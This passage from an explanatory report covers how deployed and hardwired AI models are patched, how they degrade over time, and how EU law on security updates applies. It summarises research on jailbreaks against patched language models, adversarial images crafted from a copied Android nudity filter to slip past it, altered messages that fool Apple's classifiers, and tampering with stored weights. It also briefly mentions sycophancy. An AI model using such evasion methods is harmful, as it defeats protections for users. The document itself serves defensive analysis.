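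The cataloguing problem has changed little since then. In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) still found that the standard catalogues and severity scale suit fixed code better than trained models, and they proposed a separate database. Their sample entry describes an attack that reveals whether a person's record was in the training data, and lists three countermeasures. Two of them, showing only the most likely answers and rounding the probabilities, leave the model unchanged. The third, adding noise during training, requires training a new model.

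Developers can now change a model's behaviour with a small download, and researchers have begun to measure what these changes break.

### Five ways to repair a model

The repairs differ in how much of the device they need to rewrite.

| Repair | What it changes | What must be writable in the device |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Potentially every weight | All the memory that holds the weights |
| Direct editing | Selected weights | The weights in the selected layers |
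| Adapter | The results of existing layers, by adding extra trained numbers | Memory for the adapter, in a device that can apply it inside the layers |
| Learned prefix | The input, by putting trained numbers in front of it | A small memory for the prefix, in a device that can feed it to the model |
| Outside filter | Requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user | The program around the model |

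Retraining continues the network's original training with examples of the desired behaviour. It can correct many kinds of faults, but the device must then receive a complete new set of weights.

Direct editing calculates a change to certain weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question, such as who holds a political office. One method, MEMIT, changes weights in only a few layers. Editing works better for correcting a wrong fact than a harmful behavior, because a developer cannot easily express "gives dangerous advice" as a list of facts to replace.

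LoRA, the common kind of adapter, keeps the original grid of weights unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner grids to its values. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, which has about 16.8 million weights, the smallest LoRA adapter has 8,192 numbers, in two lists of 4,096. A larger adapter can make more complicated changes.

Adapters, prefixes and filters are mitigations in CERT/CC's terms, because they leave the faulty weights in the device. Removing one brings back the old behaviour, which is useful if the fix turns out to be bad.

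### A patch made of 50 vectors

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan et al., 2025) tests a learned prefix as a way to correct language models between major releases. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The patch is 50 extra vectors that the device places before every request. They work somewhat like a written instruction, but training can set their numbers to any values, so they need not correspond to any words.

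The patch consists of fifty vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 204,800 numbers in total, about 0.003% of the model's seven billion. Arif and colleagues report that the patch file is 4.71 megabytes, while the whole model is 13.04 gigabytes. Training the patch took about 1.7 hours of processor time, compared with about 96 hours for retraining the model to be safer.

The aim is to make the flawed model behave like a safer reference model. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A quantity called the KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. If M is the flawed model, M′ the reference model, P the prefix and x a request, the ideal prefix is the one that minimises

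average over x of KL( M′(next token | x) ‖ M(next token | P, x) ).

Calculating this requires the probabilities from both models, but a company may have only the text that the reference model generates. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate the ideal in two stages, without changing M's weights.

In the first stage, the reference model generates answers to a set of requests. Training then adjusts the prefix so that M assigns a high probability to each token of those answers, given the request and the tokens before it. The penalty is the sum of −log(probability) over all the tokens, so a token to which M assigns a low probability adds a lot to it.

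The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same request, a safe one from the reference model and an unsafe one from M. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives each pair a score:

r = log(patched probability of safe answer ÷ original probability) − log(patched probability of unsafe answer ÷ original probability).

The penalty is −log σ(0.1 × r), where the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A patch with no effect has a score r of 0 and a penalty of 0.69. If the patch makes the safe answer ten times as likely and the unsafe answer a tenth as likely, r rises to about 4.6 and the penalty falls to 0.49.

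For the toxicity patch, Arif and colleagues discarded pairs in which the two answers were similarly toxic or the "safe" answer was still too toxic. Both stages were necessary, because the first alone produced fluent text that was nearly as toxic as before, and the second alone reduced toxicity but made the writing worse.

### How well the patch worked

In the main toxicity test, each model continued every prompt 25 times. A prompt counted as a failure if any of the 25 continuations was toxic, so the failure rates are much higher than the share of toxic answers a user would see.

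| Model | Original | With a written safety instruction | With the patch | Safer reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The patch was far better than the written instruction for all three models and also worked on a separate set of prompts. The size of the improvement is less certain. For Llama-2-7B, Arif and colleagues report a failure rate of 12.5% in this test, 18.3% in a run with only five continuations per prompt, and 43% in an experiment that combined several patches. Fewer continuations should produce fewer failures, so the number of continuations does not explain the difference.

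A LoRA adapter with 40 million parameters reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the patch. The adapter slowed the model by 24%, while the patch slowed it by 2.5%. A device with little spare memory or power would therefore lose little toxicity reduction by using the patch.

To test a patch for harmful requests, Arif and colleagues trained three models to follow instructions without teaching them to refuse, then patched them. The models gave unsafe answers to between 68% and 70% of 320 harmful requests before the patch, and to none with it. The patched models also matched the reference models to four decimal places on a measure of how predictable their text was, which suggests that their refusals were nearly identical. Arif and colleagues measured the effect on general knowledge only for the toxicity patch, so this patch's effect on ordinary answers is unclear.

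Another patch, meant to reduce gender bias, almost eliminated words such as "he" and "she" from the answers. In the examples, one way the patched model avoided these words was to give nearly the same answer to different prompts. It continued a sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting by describing both friends as "very social and outgoing". An automatic test for gendered words would count both answers as successes, though neither follows from its prompt.

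The reference model does not have to come from the same developer. The patch for Llama-2 worked better when Llama-3 or Aya-23 supplied the safe answers than when a safer version of Llama-2 supplied them. Anyone with a model's weights and access to a safer model could therefore make a patch after the original developer had closed.

### Repairs for a hardwired chip: an inference

Arif and colleagues ran their patches on ordinary graphics processors, so we can only infer that some of these repairs would also work on a hardwired chip such as HC1.

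Retraining and direct editing are impossible if all the weights are permanent. Li's proposed compromise, which keeps the attention layers rewritable, would allow limited retraining but probably not editing with MEMIT, because MEMIT changes layers that Li would make permanent.

An adapter could work on a chip like HC1, which has rewritable memory to hold it. If the designer left out that memory or the circuits that apply the adapter, no later download could add them. The amount of memory also limits how large the adapter can be.

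A prefix requires less of the chip because it enters with the input and needs no connection to the individual layers. The chip must still accept vectors that do not correspond to words. A chip that accepts only token numbers and looks up their vectors in read-only memory cannot take the prefix as input. The maker could instead use another computer to calculate the prefix's effect on each layer, then load the results into the memory that holds the conversation, if the chip allows this. Otherwise, the owner could still use a written instruction, which worked much less well in the toxicity tests.

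An outside filter could run on an ordinary processor beside the chip, whatever the chip contains.

The maker would need to train any adapter or prefix against the chip's exact weights, which may be rounded versions of the originals. Rounding alone does not seem to prevent such training, since the models in the harmful-request tests stored their weights in only 4 bits each. A patch that works on one chip should work on every other chip with the same weights.

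### New errors in new versions

A corrected model can fail at something the old one did properly, which researchers call a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looks for such cases in real updates to open language models with between seven and nine billion weights. In one question, Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each class has 15 students, and each student pays $15. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. The newer Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is her income from one weekday and Saturday.

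Qwen3 was better on average, as were the new models in the other updates. Sheng and Lu also gave the models 164 small programming tasks. In each of five updates, the new model failed 10 to 17 of the tasks that the old one had solved. The old models had solved at most 125 tasks, so each new model failed at least 8% of those its predecessor had solved. These updates were whole new versions, and a narrow repair should usually change less. The models also answered without an extended reasoning phase, which might have caught some of the mistakes.

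Further training does not always do much damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counted answers that changed from right to wrong and generally found low to moderate losses, along with moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic when the training started from a base model. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) identifies adding new categories as the most likely cause of these right-to-wrong changes, called negative flips. A factory camera that learns to recognise a new part could therefore start misreading an old one.

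A device could keep both the old and the repaired version of a model and send risky requests to the old one. If the repair is a prefix or an adapter, this takes almost no extra storage, because both versions use the same weights. But the device would have to know which requests were risky, and Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that worked for every task and update. When they sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, the overall result clearly improved in only one of three highlighted cases.

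A repair can also affect behaviour closely related to its target. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can make a model less willing to correct a wrong answer when the user supplies real evidence.

Successive patches may also undo each other. Arif and colleagues started with the toxicity patch for Llama-2-7B, which had a failure rate of 43% in this experiment. When they trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, the rate rose to 58%, even though they mixed in examples from the first task. Adding a third goal, refusing harmful requests, raised it to 85%. Freezing each finished patch and placing the next one beside it led to a higher rate of 93%. Averaging three separately trained patches removed nearly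 all the benefit. A maker that patched a model repeatedly would need to rerun all the earlier tests after each patch.

### Damage from editing weights

Direct editing most resembles a software patch, but its side effects can escape the usual tests. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then asked it about facts that had not been edited. For each question, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The original model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, and the model edited with MEMIT answered 45.4%.

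A cautiously trained LoRA adapter caused a similar fall, to 47.1%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, stayed at 62.75%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the repair was harmless. Anand's test always gave the model conflicting documents, so the loss in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

MEMIT had changed weights in five layers, and Anand tested which of them caused the damage. Applying the change to any one layer had almost no effect, so an engineer who inspected the layers one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Reversing the change in any one layer removed only about half the damage.

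In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, the MMLU score fell to about chance level. The standard measure of editing success was still 100%, because it checks only whether the model ranks the new answer above the old one. Under more realistic conditions, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that when edits were made one after another, most methods reliably made the intended change in only 9.3% of cases on average. The best method did so in 40.5% of cases.

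The same editing method can work on one model and ruin another. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested up to 100 successive medical edits. AlphaEdit preserved most of the models' abilities, while Llama models edited with MEMIT scored zero on two general tests and produced strings of random punctuation. In Anand's longer test on Qwen, MEMIT did fairly well, but the model edited with AlphaEdit did no better than guessing.

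Newer methods may be safer. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that a model kept nearly all its general abilities after 10,000 simultaneous edits, and *ManiEdit* (2026) reports similar stability after 500 successive edits, by which point three rival methods had collapsed. Both results come from the methods' inventors and rely on the kind of general tests that missed the damage in Anand's experiment. A maker might also need only a few edits, which would carry less risk than hundreds.

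### Attacks that survive the repair

Controller makers sometimes changed their software just enough to stop one known attack, and a model's developer can make the same mistake. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that every trained model was still vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its defences worked. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted that an attack developed on one model often works on another, so a retrained model may have the same weakness.

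Arif and colleagues obtained better results against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. They tried three kinds on 100 harmful requests. All of them succeeded against the unpatched models and none against the patched ones. But the attacks were fairly weak. One could make only five attempts per request, and another was a simplified version of a stronger method. Arif and colleagues leave open whether attackers who adapt to the patch could defeat it. Even without an attacker, nearly half the prompts in the toxicity test could still draw toxic text from the patched Llama-3-8B within 25 tries.

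## What goes wrong with a frozen model as time passes?

Insulin pump software that calculates a dose correctly on the day of sale will calculate the same correct dose in year ten. A frozen model also keeps the same weights, but its answers are right only while the patterns in its training data still hold, and those patterns can change. The model can therefore get worse without an attack or a design mistake. Attackers can also copy a model from a device and study the copy for as long as they like.

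Firmware can also go wrong when its surroundings change. The old defibrillator firmware described earlier malfunctioned after the company updated the patient's bedside monitor. But an engineer can list most of the points where firmware depends on other equipment. A model depends on every regularity it picked up in training, and nobody has a list of those.

### How an unchanged model loses accuracy

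Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Suppose a hospital has a model that flags patients likely to become seriously ill. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because the hospital starts to treat older patients or buys a laboratory machine that reports slightly higher values. In prevalence shift, serious illness becomes more or less common. In concept shift, often called concept drift, the same input comes to mean something different. For example, a patient with no recent clinic visits was probably healthy before the COVID-19 pandemic, but in 2020 might have been ill and avoiding the clinic.

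A fall in prevalence can make warnings less reliable even if the model still distinguishes patients who will become ill from those who will not as well as it ever did. Say the model flags 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. In the first year, 100 of 1,000 patients become ill. The model flags 80 of them and 90 others, so 47% of its warnings are right. A few years later, only 50 in 1,000 become ill. The model flags 40 of them and 95 others, so 30% of its warnings are right. The hospital could reduce the false alarms without new weights by raising the risk threshold for a warning, but the model would then miss more of the patients who need help.

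### Fixed models followed over time

The US Veterans Health Administration calculates a weekly risk score for its primary care patients. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studied how well one version of this score performed over time. Its formula, which is much simpler than a neural network, came from 2016 data. The researchers applied it unchanged to 27.8 million yearly records from 2016 to 2020 and checked whether each patient died or entered hospital within 90 days. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The scores did not change significantly from 2016 to 2018, and the decline coincided with the pandemic.

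Most of the decline seems to have happened because bad outcomes became less common. The share of patients who died or were hospitalized fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the tenth of patients with the highest scores included about 48% of them at both the start and the end of the period. Because the score always puts a tenth of patients in that group, fewer bad outcomes meant more false alarms. A newly trained score would have had much the same problem. Some inputs had also shifted, including hospital admissions, office visits and telehealth, but the decline was no smaller when Kolla and colleagues rebuilt the score without those inputs.

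Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their warning thresholds. One measure of performance was the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing. The other measure was calibration, or how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk each and only 20 become ill, it is badly calibrated, even if it ranks patients well. A calibration slope below the ideal of 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

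| What the system predicts | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before deployment | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes after CT or MRI scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration worsened first. In the first six months, the AUROC of the deterioration and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes had already dropped below 0.9. Part of the decline may come from the move from test data to daily use. But all four systems ranked patients less well after month six than before it, so time probably mattered too.

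The decline was more closely linked to missing and late data than to changes in the patients. Recent vital signs and laboratory results were missing more often when the deterioration and sepsis models made their predictions. This is a correlation from one organisation, but the mechanism is plausible. If a hospital changes the time at which nurses fill in a form, it may spoil a model's input without anyone thinking of it as a change to the model.

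Some models age much faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* describes a classifier for questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

In the 2026 paper, the model's AUROC fell from about 0.76 at the start to below 0.45, worse than guessing, after 52 weeks without retraining. Retraining every three months generally kept it between 0.65 and 0.70.

Other models lose little or no accuracy over several years. Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested a system that finds cases of self-harm in nurses' notes from emergency departments. They built it from notes written at a Melbourne hospital between 2012 and 2017 and did not update it afterwards, not even its list of 43,909 misspellings. On 329,655 notes from the next four years at the same hospital, it matched its original test score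 of 0.84 on a measure that combines how many cases it finds with how many of its alarms are right. At a regional hospital 150 kilometres away, it scored 0.78. Nurses there used different language, and self-harm more often involved taking medication. Changing hospitals lowered the score more than four years at the first one did, so a maker that sends the same frozen model to hundreds of sites may face distribution shift on the first day.

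*RegimeFormer* (2026) reports similar stability for a frozen model of proteins. The correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results changed by an average of only 0.006 when it was tested on results released later, though it did better on some experiments and worse on others. Protein chemistry stays the same from year to year, unlike the habits of website users and hospital staff.

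These cases make it hard to give a typical lifespan for a model. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset degraded, but warns that this figure does not predict how many pathology tools will degrade. A more advanced model does not necessarily degrade less. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested models on old yearbook photographs and measured a decay of 7.1% for a small, simple network and 9.1% for a version of CLIP, a much larger model, although CLIP was slightly more accurate on later photographs overall.

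There is little evidence about concept drift in the tiny models that run in sensors. A survey by Raghuwanshi and colleagues included only 12 works on it. The vibration sensor in a ventilation shaft could face this problem if someone replaced the motor with one that normally vibrates differently.

### When retraining does harm

Retraining a model on new data does not always improve it. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of updating a model that predicts whether a young person with type 1 diabetes will have a week of dangerously high blood sugar. The study used about 11,300 weekly observations of 496 people under 20. Retraining on all past data, or on a random sample of it, worked best. Retraining on only the latest batch made performance less stable and widened the differences between groups, such as patients from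 richer and poorer families. The original model, left unchanged, did not always perform worst.

A model can also corrupt the data used to train its successor. CHARTwatch, a model at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. If doctors respond and the patient recovers, the records show a high-risk patient who stayed well. A model retrained on those records learns to rate similar patients as low-risk. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage by combining a review of 100 alerts with simulated retraining. Each round of retraining lowered a measure similar to the AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Leaving flagged patients who stayed well out of the retraining data may reduce the problem.

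The same effect makes it harder to judge a frozen model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* explains that a model can seem to overestimate risk because doctors acted on its warnings and prevented the outcome. The deterioration and sepsis systems in Kopanitsa's study came to overestimate risk, and successful treatment could be part of the reason.

Retraining still helps when conditions change sharply. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes simulations of the pandemic in which retrained sepsis models outperformed unchanged ones. It also cites evidence that repeated updates can produce more false alarms while the overall score looks stable. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the older model's mistakes. Retraining a hardwired model also requires new chips, so its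 owner would have reason to tolerate far more mistakes than the owner of a model in a data centre.

### What attackers can learn from a copy

An attacker who wants to fool a model in a data centre has to send it requests, which the operator can record and limit. A model on a phone is outside its developer's control, and an attacker with a copy can test it millions of times without anyone knowing.

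Google's SafetyCore service, introduced on Android phones in November 2024, contains a model that recognises nudity in images. Google Messages uses it to blur such images and show a warning. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied the model from a phone and used the copy to design slightly altered images that the model misjudged. An attacker could use this method to get an explicit image past the filter or to make the filter blur a harmless one.

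Correcting the model's response to one altered image would achieve little, because an attacker can generate countless variants of that image. Training a model on many altered images offers some protection but often worsens its general performance. Google can at least send phones a new model and make attackers start again. If the model were frozen, a successful attack would keep working as long as the phones stayed in use.

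An input that fools one copy of a model should also fool every other copy with the same weights and software, much as one attack works on all identical routers. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, found evidence of this in Apple's products. They collected 1,137 model files from devices and system software and could read the weights in 368. One model sorts text messages into categories. They changed its answer for 13 of 20 test messages by altering the messages in ways a reader would not see, and the results were identical on three copies from different Apple systems.

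Twenty messages are too few to show how often this would work in practice, and the results do not mean that Apple's phones are easy to break into. Apple rejected three other reports from Agyemang and colleagues because the problems did not cross a security boundary, and the researchers agreed. But they found that four message-filter files from an iPhone X running iOS 16.7 were identical to files in iOS 26.1. A model can therefore stay the same for several generations of software even when its maker can easily update it.

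How worried an owner should be depends on what the attacker needs. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a review of attacks on mobile AI, that many attacks assume the attacker has a great deal of access or knowledge. Changing the weights on someone else's phone, for example, requires access to the model files on that phone, but fooling the model may require only a picture or a message. An attacker can do the difficult work of making that picture or message on their own phone, then send it to other people's.

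Defences are partial and often make the device slower or harder to build. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*. About a third of the papers on attacks concerned inputs that fool a model, but none of the papers on defences addressed such inputs, and half of them tried to stop people from stealing models. General research on these inputs exists, but the imbalance suggests that work on devices has paid more attention to the developer's property than to the user's safety.

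Preventing copying would not protect an open-weight model. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Taalas's HC1 chip, and look for weaknesses without access to the chip. The chip's weights are rounded, so some attacks might not carry over exactly, but an attacker could test them on the public service.

### Why nobody may notice

A controller with faulty firmware may crash and stop a machine, but a model that has lost accuracy usually keeps producing answers in the same format and at the same speed. If an attacker fools an image filter, for example, the filter reports that it found nothing.

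Someone has to compare the model's answers with what happened to find its errors, and that information can arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, staff usually knew within three days whether a patient had deteriorated, but confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks. Missing and delayed inputs were visible immediately and gave an early sign of trouble, but only to someone who was tracking them.

The wrong summary figure can also hide a decline. The veterans' risk score classified about 89.9% of patients correctly at both the start and end of the study. Most patients stayed out of hospital, and the score was right about nearly all of them, so the total stayed the same even as its warnings became less reliable. The AUROC was stable too. Kolla and colleagues found the decline by looking at the patients with the highest scores, who were the most likely to receive extra care.

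These hospitals had electronic records linking millions of predictions to outcomes. The maker of a device that sends nothing back sees neither the predictions nor the outcomes. SafetyCore analyses images on the phone to protect the user's privacy, so Google cannot look through them for mistakes. The owner of a single device sees too few cases to recognise a pattern. A factory manager whose sensor misses one failing motor may blame bad luck, even if the same model has missed a hundred others elsewhere.

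### Is a frozen model at least predictable?

Keeping a model fixed protects patients from the side effects of new weights and lets evidence about the model accumulate. Rozova and colleagues could test one model on four years of notes. If the model had been replaced each year, they would have had only one year of evidence for each version.

But a fixed model is predictable only in that the same input produces the same result. That does not make its accuracy predictable, as the sepsis system shows. A test before deployment measures performance on the data of that time, so someone has to repeat it with new data to find out whether the result still holds. The stability also helps attackers, because whatever they learn about the model stays true.

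Protection from tampering is a stronger argument. An attacker who takes over an update system could send a harmful model to every device at once, but not to devices that accept no updates. Agyemang and colleagues disabled the protections on a test device, changed a few stored numbers in one of Apple's models, and reversed its prediction for seven of eight inputs. An ordinary iPhone guards against this by sealing its system files, but storing the weights in a chip's wiring would make such changes impossible. An attacker could still alter an adapter stored in rewritable memory beside the weights, or use inputs that fool the model.

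A maker can have the advantages of a fixed model, apart from this protection, without giving up the ability to change it. It can leave the weights alone for years, test each proposed replacement against the old version, and reject any that is not worth the risk. Giving up updates altogether makes most sense for a model whose task barely changes and whose mistakes do little harm. It is much harder to justify for a model that predicts sepsis, because even a change in when nurses record vital signs may make its predictions unreliable.

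## Do laws that require updates reach these devices and models?

From 11 December 2027, most companies that sell connected products in the European Union will have to deal with security flaws in those products for at least five years. This duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act would have covered the home routers and factory controllers described earlier if they had gone on sale in the EU after that date. It does not cover pacemakers or insulin pumps, which have their own rules. Lawmakers wrote the Act mainly with program code in mind, so it is uncertain how some of it applies to a model's weights.

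Only the Act's articles and annexes bind companies. Its preamble, a list of numbered recitals, helps courts interpret them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. This guidance is not binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. In its briefing *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Jones Day still expects national authorities to consult the guidance to interpret the Act consistently.

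### What a maker has to do

The Act applies to hardware and software whose normal or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that does not state the Commission's official position, explains that the Act excludes a dishwasher that cannot connect to anything but covers a controller that reads a sensor over a cable. An industrial machine can therefore be covered even if it never connects to the internet.

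The Act places most duties on the manufacturer, which it defines as whoever sells the product under its own name, even if another company designed and built it. In the router trade that Schneier described, the brand-name company would therefore be responsible for the whole router, including the software it bought with the chip. If the chip supplier will not help fix a flaw, that company has to write a patch, replace the component or switch off the affected function.

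The duties cover most of the update path, but they are weaker towards the end of it.

| Step in the update path | What the maker must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Publish a contact address and a disclosure policy, list the main software components, test regularly | How often to test, which depends on the risk |
| Fix | Deal with vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk | Some flaws need no patch |
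| Approve | Assess the product again after a "substantial modification" | Whether a particular update is one |
| Sign and deliver | Distribute updates securely and free of charge | Makers of custom products can agree to charge a business customer |
| Install | Switch on automatic updates by default where appropriate | Users can opt out, and many industrial products are exempt |
| Confirm | Tell users about the flaw and what to do | Nobody has to check that every device has the update |

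The contact address alone would change a lot, since most makers in Copper Horse's survey offered none.

A maker does not have to patch every flaw. The European Commission's FAQs describe a smart-home hub that a remote attacker could take over, which probably needs an immediate patch. If a router contains faulty code that its firmware never runs, the maker could record the flaw and remove the code in the next regular release. If an attacker could use a flaw in an office printer only by breaking a seal, taking the printer apart and soldering wires to its circuit board, advice to users may be enough. Many of the remedies the Act allows are therefore mitigations in CERT/CC's terms.

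Before selling a product, the maker must show that it meets the Act's requirements. Makers can usually assess their own products, but firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessor. A product that follows an officially recognised technical standard is presumed to comply. No such standard was available when the Commission published its guidance, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act.

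### How long support lasts

The support period has to reflect how long people are likely to use the product. The maker must consider what users reasonably expect, what the product is for and any other EU law on its lifetime. It may also consider how long its competitors and component suppliers offer support. The minimum is five years, unless people will use the product for less time. The preamble gives a pandemic contact-tracing app as an example of a short-lived product, and lists routers, microprocessors and operating systems as products that often need more than five years of support.

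The maker must tell buyers the month and year support ends. Most of the product pages that FTC staff checked gave no such date. Each update must also stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. Someone who factory-resets an old device can then reinstall its past fixes.

Each unit has its own support period, which starts when the unit first goes on the EU market, not when a customer buys it. In an example from the European Commission's FAQs, a company supplies 10,000 units in January 2028 with five years of support. A shop may still sell unsold units after January 2033, although their support has ended. The buyer can see the end date but may not realise that a new product will get no more fixes.

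### Reporting, recalls and fines

The part of the Act that covers reporting has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more detail within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. It must also inform affected users. These duties cover products sold before the Act, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they continue after support ends.

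According to the July guidance, a maker need not report exploitation that it already knew about before 11 September 2026. On that reading, Rockwell would not have to report the attacks on its shared key, because those attacks became public in March 2026. But if attackers begin using another old flaw in 2027, the product's maker will have to report the attacks, even if it has known about the flaw for years.

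From December 2027, under EU law, a maker that finds its product does not comply must correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. National authorities can order the same measures. They can also act against a compliant product if it poses a significant security risk and endangers, for example, people's health. Unlike some American medical recalls, an EU recall aims to get the product back from its users.

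The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher only for companies with a turnover above €600 million. A fine of that size would cost the imaginary router maker more than the $100,000 it could save by not writing a patch. But the maker would be fined only if somebody noticed the missing patch and the flaw appeared during the router's support period.

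### A controller that runs for 20 years

Suppose a company sells a factory controller in 2028 to a plant that plans to use it until 2048. Five years of support would end in 2033, 15 years before the plant plans to stop using it. That is almost certainly too short under the Act, which requires the support period to reflect expected use. The Act's preamble names industrial control systems as products that stay in use for much longer than five years.

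It is less clear that the company must offer the full 20 years. The preamble calls for "longer support periods" for products that are used longer. But according to the European Commission's FAQs, makers need not match the support period to the expected use, because they can weigh other factors too. The company might choose 12 years and point out that its chip supplier and its competitors offer no more. A regulator could disagree, but the law contains no formula for settling the dispute.

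With 12 years of support, the company has to deal with new vulnerabilities until March 2040. If the chip supplier's support ends in 2035, the company must find another way to repair the chip's software for the last five years. If the company releases a patch in 2036, it does not have to install the patch automatically, because an unexpected restart could disrupt the plant. The plant may wait a year for its next shutdown to install the patch, and the company is not responsible for the delay.

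A patch released in January 2040 must stay available until January 2050, so the plant can still download it after support ends. But if a researcher finds a new flaw in 2041, the company has no duty to repair it. If attackers exploit that flaw, the company must report the attacks and inform users, even if no fix is coming. The plant would have to replace the controller or protect it for the remaining seven years.

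Under the preamble, makers should consider releasing the source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will continue the repairs, but they are not required to. The plant could insist on such a release in its 2028 contract, while it still has bargaining power.

Regulators will publish average support periods for each type of product, and the Commission can set a higher minimum where those periods look too short. Without that power, companies could justify short periods by citing their competitors'. For example, if every controller maker offered ten years of support, that would come to seem normal even for plants that run for thirty years.

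### What the Act leaves out

The largest gap is equipment already in use. Products that reached the EU market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from every requirement except reporting, unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. The exemption applies to individual units, not designs, so a controller designed in 2015 but manufactured in 2028 has to comply. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July guidance, adds that the manufacturer need not redesign the controller if a risk assessment shows that its existing protections are good enough.

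A substantial modification is a change that affects whether a product meets the Act's security requirements or that alters the purpose for which the maker assessed it. In an example from the European Commission's FAQs, a smart TV sold in mid-2027 stays exempt if the maker fixes a bug in 2028, but the maker has to bring it into compliance if an update in 2029 lets it control other devices in the home. Orrick reports that the later guidance is milder and does not require makers who modify an older product to bring all of it into compliance. On either reading, makers have a reason to stop adding features to old products, but less reason to withhold security fixes, which usually are not substantial modifications.

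The Act also does little when a maker goes out of business. A company that is closing down and can no longer comply must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. Nobody has to take over its duties, and it does not have to set aside money, source code or signing keys for a successor. The waterworks whose pump supplier went bankrupt would be warned, but its pump controller would remain unpatchable.

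The Act covers flaws in hardware, but it does not ban parts that cannot be changed. Products have to allow security updates "where applicable", and a maker can argue in its risk assessment that a requirement does not suit a particular product. A small block of permanent start-up code would probably be allowed, since it protects the rest of the device. The maker must still handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, and if a serious flaw turns up in a part that cannot be changed, the maker has to reduce the risk in some other way.

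Sometimes no such way exists. According to the European Commission's FAQs, the maker may then have to withdraw or recall the product, though such cases are expected to be exceptional. The start-up flaw in the Siemens S7-1500 would probably not lead to a recall, because owners can restrict physical access to the controller. Rockwell's shared key, which attackers have already exploited, would be a stronger case for a recall if the company sold the same design in 2028. Even then, Rockwell could argue that its protected form of communication is an adequate mitigation. The maker's own duty to recall ends with the support period.

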